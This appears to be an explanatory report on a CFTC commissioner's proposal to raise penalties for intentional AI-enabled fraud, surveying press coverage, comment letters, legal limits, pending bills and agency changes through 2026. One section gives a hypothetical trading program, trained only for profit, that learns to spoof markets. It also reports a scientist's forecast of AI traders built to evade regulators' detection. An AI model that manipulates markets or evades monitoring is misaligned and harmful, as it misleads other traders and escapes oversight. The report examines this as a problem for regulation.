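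FindKnowDo's *CFTC Commissioner Urges Stronger AI Oversight in Financial Services* describes heightened penalties for those who use AI to violate the rules intentionally, whereas Johnson had spoken of people who intentionally use AI. The two kinds of intent usually occur together, but a firm might deliberately use AI for trading and break a rule only through recklessness.

CoinGeek's headline credited the proposal to the CFTC as a whole, although the article attributes it to Johnson. The article mentions three proposals but describes only two, leaving out her principles-based framework. It also quotes Behnam, the chairman, welcoming the agency's first chief AI officer. A reader who remembered the headline and Behnam's name could easily attribute the proposal to him.

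*CFTC commissioner calls for artificial intelligence fraud task force* (Khasawneh, 2024) could have caused similar confusion. The day after the December advisory, it reported a commissioner's call for a task force. Johnson had made that call in her statement on the advisory, but the picture with the article was labeled with Behnam's name. By contrast, PYMNTS's *CFTC to Monitor Use of AI in Derivatives Markets* quoted Behnam on the technology-neutral approach and Johnson separately. None of these articles reports that Behnam proposed heightened penalties.

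### Responses from commissioners and market participants

Neither Pham nor the trade bodies and nonprofits discussed here are known to have responded directly to Johnson's penalty proposal. On the day of Johnson's May 2024 statement, Pham praised the committee for leading the agency's work on AI (*Opening Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham before the Technology Advisory Committee*, 2024). This was general support for studying AI and does not show what she thought about fines. Mersinger's position is unclear.

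Comments on the CFTC staff's request were due two months after Johnson's speech, so commenters could have supported or opposed her idea in answering the question about new policies. But the letters mostly discussed how to regulate firms that use AI lawfully. Powell (2024), in *Groups press CFTC on risks of AI in financial markets*, describes a split between consumer groups, which warned of volatility and opaque systems, and industry groups, which urged restraint.

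Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, came closest to supporting Johnson's proposal. It argued in its letter to the CFTC that enforcement capabilities, tools and sanctions "must be dramatically increased throughout the financial industry" to deter abuses of AI. But it did not mention the proposal or ask for a separate penalty for using AI, and larger sanctions for all fraud would also satisfy its request.

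The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), a nonprofit that follows agricultural markets, shared some of Johnson's concerns. In its *Request for Comment on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in CFTC Regulated Markets* (2024), IATP predicted that AI would make manipulation harder to detect and intent harder to prove. But it proposed a different remedy if AI-enabled fraud became endemic. It wanted the CFTC to designate the perpetrators as "bad actors" and watch them more closely, which would raise the chance of catching repeat offenders without changing the fine.

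Industry groups opposed rules aimed at AI itself. SIFMA, a trade association for brokers, banks and asset managers, argued in *Request for Comment on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in CFTC Regulated Markets* (2024) that existing regulations were sufficient and that the CFTC should focus on activities and outcomes. FIA (2024) also recommended a technology-neutral approach, in a joint letter with the exchange operators CME and ICE. They warned that defining AI would be "very challenging and require considerable resources", according to FinanceFeeds' *FIA urges CFTC to regulate use cases rather than AI itself*.

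These arguments could count against a heightened penalty, because it would depend on more than outcomes and require the definition that FIA wanted to avoid. However, SIFMA and FIA were mainly trying to protect lawful businesses from burdensome rules. A firm could want freedom to use AI in its own trading and still support a heavier penalty for a swindler who clones its director's voice.

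## What the law allows and what was done by the end of 2026

The CFTC could put Johnson's proposal into effect by seeking heavier penalties in individual cases or by announcing in a policy or rule that it would do so. Congress could also raise the maximum penalty. By December 2026, no known CFTC case, policy or rule had raised a penalty because the offender used AI, and Congress had not changed the maximum.

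### Asking for more within the maximum

The CFTC can seek a heavier penalty without a new rule, because the law already lets it weigh the gravity of a violation. Enforcement staff would recommend a larger sum and the Commission would vote to seek it. The defendant has to agree to the amount in a settlement, but in a contested court case the judge sets it and can ignore the CFTC's request.

A defendant could argue that AI made no difference to the harm, or that others paid smaller penalties for the same conduct. Since December 2025, defendants have had a better chance to make such arguments before the CFTC files a case. They normally get 30 days instead of 14 to respond to the charges staff plan to recommend, and the Commission receives every response, according to Paul, Weiss.

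Under *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the CFTC cannot use its own forum to impose a heightened penalty for fraud on a defendant who insists on a jury, though it can still settle cases there. Spafford and colleagues see it as an open question whether exchanges, which also fine traders for fraud and manipulation, might face similar challenges.

A jury probably would not have to decide whether the defendant used AI if the answer affected only the size of the penalty within the maximum. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a judge may set the amount of a civil penalty once a jury has found the defendant liable. If Congress allowed a higher maximum only for offenses involving AI, defendants would have a stronger argument that a jury must decide whether they used it, because in criminal cases a jury must normally find any fact that raises the maximum sentence.

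Some recent judgments left little room for an increase. The table shows four results from 2025 that Paul, Weiss describe.

| Defendants | Restitution or disgorgement | Civil monetary penalty | Penalty as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign operators of a binary options scheme | $112.9 million | $338.7 million | 3 |
| Two foreign nationals with a fictitious automated trading program | More than $32 million | $96.5 million | About 3 |
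| Their head trader in Florida | $289,000 | $867,000 | 3 |
| Safeguard Metals and Jeffrey Ikahn | $25.6 million | $25.6 million | 1 |

If the sums repaid roughly equal the gains, the first three penalties were already at the maximum for a single violation, so the CFTC could not have obtained more for AI use without proving further violations. In a case like Safeguard Metals, where the penalty was about a third of that maximum, AI use could have led to a higher penalty.

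### Announcing a policy or rule

Johnson wanted potential offenders to know about heightened penalties in advance, which calls for a published policy. Enforcement staff can issue an advisory on their own, and the Commission can vote to issue a formal policy statement, but neither would bind a court.

New leadership can also easily undo an advisory. The one staff issued in February 2025 replaced guidance from six earlier advisories and the enforcement manual. Thirteen months later, the new enforcement director, David Miller, announced that his staff would soon rescind it, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. An advisory on AI penalties issued under Behnam might not have lasted any longer.

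A regulation would be more durable, because the CFTC would normally have to invite public comment before adopting or repealing it. But anyone it affected could challenge it in court as unreasonable or beyond the agency's powers. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Courts would probably uphold a rule that told staff to treat AI use as an aggravating factor, but they would strike down one that allowed a penalty of four times the gain, because Congress set the limit at three.

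Since September 2025, any such decision has been up to one person, first Pham and then Selig. The market commentator John Lothian warned in *The CFTM's One-Man Rule Is an Affront to Markets and Democracy* (Lothian, 2026) that concentrating power in this way increases the risk of legal challenges. Selig defended his role as sole commissioner before the House Agriculture Committee in April 2026, according to FIA's *CFTC chief defends oversight as Congress presses on insider trading risks* (2026).

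### The Warner-Kennedy bill

Only Congress can raise the maximum penalty. The U.S. Congress' *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2023), which Goldsmith Romero cited as a model, would have tripled the maximum in SEC cases "involving the use of machine-manipulated media", which roughly means deepfakes. Courts could still have imposed less, although people often describe the provision as triple penalties.

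The bill would have brought the SEC's maximum penalty for AI-enabled fraud closer to the CFTC's. For each violation, the SEC can ask a court for a fixed sum or the offender's gain, whichever is greater. For a deepfake fraud that made $2 million, the bill would have raised the maximum from $2 million to $6 million. The CFTC can already seek $6 million for a fraud that made $2 million, whether or not it used AI. If Congress copied the provision into the Commodity Exchange Act, the CFTC's maximum would become nine times the gain, or $18 million.

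A separate provision, not limited to deepfakes, would treat anyone who deployed an AI model as having had the state of mind that securities law requires for whatever the model did. They could avoid this by showing that they had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent the violation, such as adopting and enforcing written safeguards.

Neither provision covered the CFTC, because both amended the Securities Exchange Act. The bill would have affected derivatives only indirectly, through the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that includes the CFTC's chairman. The council would have had to look for gaps in its members' rules on AI threats, including deepfakes used to manipulate markets.

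The bill is now defunct, according to AGORA's *FAIRR Act*, an entry in a database of AI legislation. Warner and Kennedy introduced a new version on August 6, 2026, but they appear to have dropped the triple maximum. The U.S. Congress' *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026), the official record, does not list the SEC's penalty section among the sections of the U.S. Code involved. PRIA's *FAIRR Act*, a legislation tracker's summary, does not mention triple penalties either. It describes new SEC rules on testing, monitoring and human oversight of AI, and a provision that using AI does not excuse a firm from securities law.

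### What counts as using AI?

A penalty limited to deepfakes avoids much of the problem of defining AI. Investigators may struggle to prove that a recording is fake, but the law makes clear what they have to prove. A penalty for any use of AI is harder to define and could apply to everyday tools as well as automated trading.

The *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025), a pending U.S. House bill, would increase fines for fraud committed "with the assistance of artificial intelligence." It uses the same broad definition of AI as the CFTC staff's request for comment, so the heavier fines could apply widely.

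If a swindler writes an advertisement for a fake trading fund without help, and a social network's algorithm determines who sees it, AI has arguably assisted the fraud. The same might be true if a trader spoofs by hand after a computer model has predicted where the price will go. Neither offender is an obvious target for a heightened penalty.

Congress or the CFTC could limit the penalty to cases where AI made the offense substantially more harmful or harder to detect, much as Johnson suggested in May 2024. But a court would then have to estimate what the offender could have done without AI. Congress or the CFTC could instead list particular techniques, such as voice cloning. A list would be easier for firms and courts to apply, but it would soon go out of date. A list of deepfake techniques drawn up in 2023 would not have covered the autonomous trading agents that the CFTC was discussing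 three years later.

### When nobody asked the program to manipulate

Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, raised the problem of proving intent at the CFTC's Technology Advisory Committee in January 2024. According to Nelson, he said that the intent behind spoofing or manipulation is hard to establish even when the accused is human, and asked how anyone would establish it when a computer makes the trading decisions.

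A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. A firm trains a program to trade oil futures and rewards it only for profit.

1. During training the program tries many patterns of orders, some of which include large orders that it soon cancels.
2. Prices tend to move in its favor after it places these orders, so it makes more money.
3. The training process strengthens whatever behavior came before the profit, and the program places and cancels large orders more often.
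4. The firm puts the program to work in a real market, where it misleads other traders just as a human spoofer would.

Nobody at the firm told the program to spoof, and perhaps nobody knows it does. Without proof of intent, the CFTC cannot establish spoofing, so there is no spoofing penalty to increase. Even if the CFTC proved recklessness under Rule 180.1, the heightened penalty Johnson proposed would not apply, because it is limited to intentional use.

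Wellman also expected an arms race in which regulators would train AI to detect manipulation and traders would train theirs to evade detection. The competition would improve both sides' AI and could produce what he called "super manipulators". If he is right, cases without clear human intent could become more common and harder to detect.

He thought the Warner-Kennedy bill could help with intent. If the Commodity Exchange Act had a provision like the bill's, the firm in the example would be presumed to have intended the spoofing. It could defend itself by showing, for instance, that it had tested the program for spoofing, limited how often it could cancel orders and monitored its trades, but it would probably lose if it had looked only at profits.

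This would close the gap, but it would also treat a careless firm as if it had planned a fraud. It might be fairer to punish the carelessness itself. The CFTC can already charge registered firms with failing to supervise their business. But according to Paul, Weiss, since April 2025 its other divisions have referred supervision failures to enforcement staff only if they are material. Material failures include especially egregious or prolonged deficiencies and knowing misconduct by managers.

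### Mirror Trading International and AI that did not exist

Mirror Trading International (MTI) is the South African company with the fictitious AI program that Johnson cited in July 2025. According to the CFTC's announcements, MTI and its chief executive, Cornelius Steynberg, took at least 29,421 bitcoin from the public between 2018 and 2021 and misappropriated it. At least 23,000 of the victims were in the United States.

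In April 2023 a federal court ordered Steynberg personally to pay $1,733,838,372 in restitution and a civil monetary penalty of the same amount, the largest in the CFTC's history. A separate order later that year required the company to pay restitution.

A penalty for intentional use of AI would probably have missed this fraud. Lawmakers could extend the penalty to false claims about AI, but that would be hard to justify, because a customer who loses $10,000 to a fictitious AI program is no worse off than one who loses it to a fictitious team of expert traders.

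The case also does not show that the existing maximum is too low. If Steynberg's gain was about equal to the restitution, the court could have imposed a penalty of about $5.2 billion, three times the one it imposed. The case of the fictitious automated trading program in the table above supports the same conclusion, since the court imposed a penalty of about triple the gain without any special penalty for AI.

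### Bills on criminal punishment

The AI Fraud Deterrence Act would change criminal law, not the CFTC's civil penalties. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced it on November 25, 2025. An earlier bill of the same name, from November 2024, is defunct, according to AGORA's *AI Fraud Deterrence Act*. The 2025 bill opens with examples of criminals using AI to imitate the voices of White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. In a statement quoted on Lieu's official website, Dunn argued that the law must keep up with the technology.

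The next table compares the current maximum fines for individuals with those in the bill.

| Offense | Current maximum fine | Maximum fine with AI | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mail or wire fraud | $250,000 | $1 million | 20 years, unchanged |
| Bank fraud | $1 million | $2 million | 30 years, unchanged |
| Most money laundering | $500,000 or twice the sum involved | $1 million or three times the sum involved | 20 years, unchanged |

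The bill would not lengthen the maximum prison term for any of these offenses. It would raise the maximum fine for mail and wire fraud to $1 million, but federal law already allows a fine of up to twice the offender's gain or twice the victims' loss, whichever is larger. The new limit would therefore make a difference only when the gain and the loss were both below $500,000. For a wire fraud that made $2 million, the maximum fine is already at least $4 million.

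Prosecutors could use the bill against someone who spoofed with AI, since they have charged spoofers with wire fraud before. But the bill would give the CFTC no new power to seek larger civil penalties.

Judges can already give longer sentences for elaborate frauds. The advisory federal sentencing guidelines have long recommended adding two offense levels when a fraud involves "sophisticated means", defined as especially complex or intricate conduct, and the defendant intentionally engaged in or caused that conduct. For a first offender at level 20, the increase raises the recommended sentence from 33–41 months to 41–51 months.

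The guidelines do not require a definition of AI, and they treat a network of shell companies the same way as an elaborate deepfake scheme. But their focus on complexity may not suit some AI-enabled fraud. A cheap voice-cloning app can be very effective yet so easy to use that a judge would not consider the scheme especially complex. A penalty based on harm would work better in such cases.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a much larger proposal that included the AI Fraud Deterrence Act's approach. The draft was mainly about developers of advanced AI, but it also called for heavier penalties for AI-enabled fraud, as ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reported. The penalties would apply to mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering, according to the Office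 of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The draft proposed no change to CFTC penalties.

In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements for AI developers, such as audits and incident reports, but no fraud penalties.

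Several other bills took different approaches. As of August 3, 2026, none of the following had advanced beyond introduction, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), and neither had the AI Fraud Deterrence Act:

- The AI Fraud Accountability Act would ban digital impersonation with intent to defraud and provide for cooperation with foreign police, which could help against swindlers overseas.
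- The Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act would ban the use of AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud.
- The QUIET Act would raise penalties for certain violations in which AI impersonates someone by phone or text message.

The QUIET Act comes closest to Johnson's idea because it would increase an existing penalty when the offender uses AI, but it concerns robocalls, not derivatives. Each of these bills will expire unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

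### The CFTC in 2025 and 2026

All five commissioners who served in 2024 left the CFTC in 2025. Behnam left in February, Goldsmith Romero and Mersinger in May, Johnson in September and Pham in December. Selig took office the day Pham left.

Enforcement also slowed. The CFTC brought 58 new actions in fiscal year 2024 and won a record $17.1 billion in monetary relief, but it appeared to bring fewer cases in 2025, according to Paul, Weiss. By May 2025, Pham's staff had disposed of about half their open matters, which she said would free resources to pursue fraud. In October 2026, *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks* (Garrett, 2026) reported that staffing and enforcement actions had fallen sharply during President Trump's second term. If the agency catches fewer offenders, it needs larger penalties to deter the same fraud, but it also has fewer cases in which to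 seek them.

Miller set out five enforcement priorities on March 31, 2026: insider trading, market manipulation, disruptive trading such as spoofing, retail fraud, and willful violations of money laundering and customer identification rules. He mentioned AI under retail fraud, saying that swindlers increasingly use AI-made images and videos. A large task force would pursue such schemes.

He did not announce a heavier penalty for them, at least in the remarks that Sullivan & Cromwell summarize. Miller's plan for rewarding cooperation also listed aggravating circumstances that could end a company's chance of avoiding a case altogether. They included repeated intentional or reckless misconduct, and pervasive misconduct of that kind by owners or top managers. The examples in the summary do not include AI use.

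Selig has spoken harshly about offenders without singling out those who use AI. In April 2026 he told the House Agriculture Committee that anyone who committed fraud, manipulation or insider trading would face "the full force of the law".

On AI, Selig has concentrated on innovation and the agency's own tools. In March 2026 he launched an Innovation Task Force to help develop rules for crypto, prediction markets, and AI and autonomous systems, according to Orrick's *CFTC chair announces formation of Innovation Task Force* (2026). In October he said the CFTC was building AI to police its markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. The policing tools continue Behnam's effort to raise the chance of catching offenders.

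The task force also organized a public forum on October 28 about AI agents that trade on their own, partly to discuss what oversight their transactions might need, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026). Such agents could make Wellman's problem of intent more pressing. Selig promised a "grounded" approach that took account of the risks and asked the industry for its views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. Behnam's staff had issued their own request for comment on AI nearly three years earlier.
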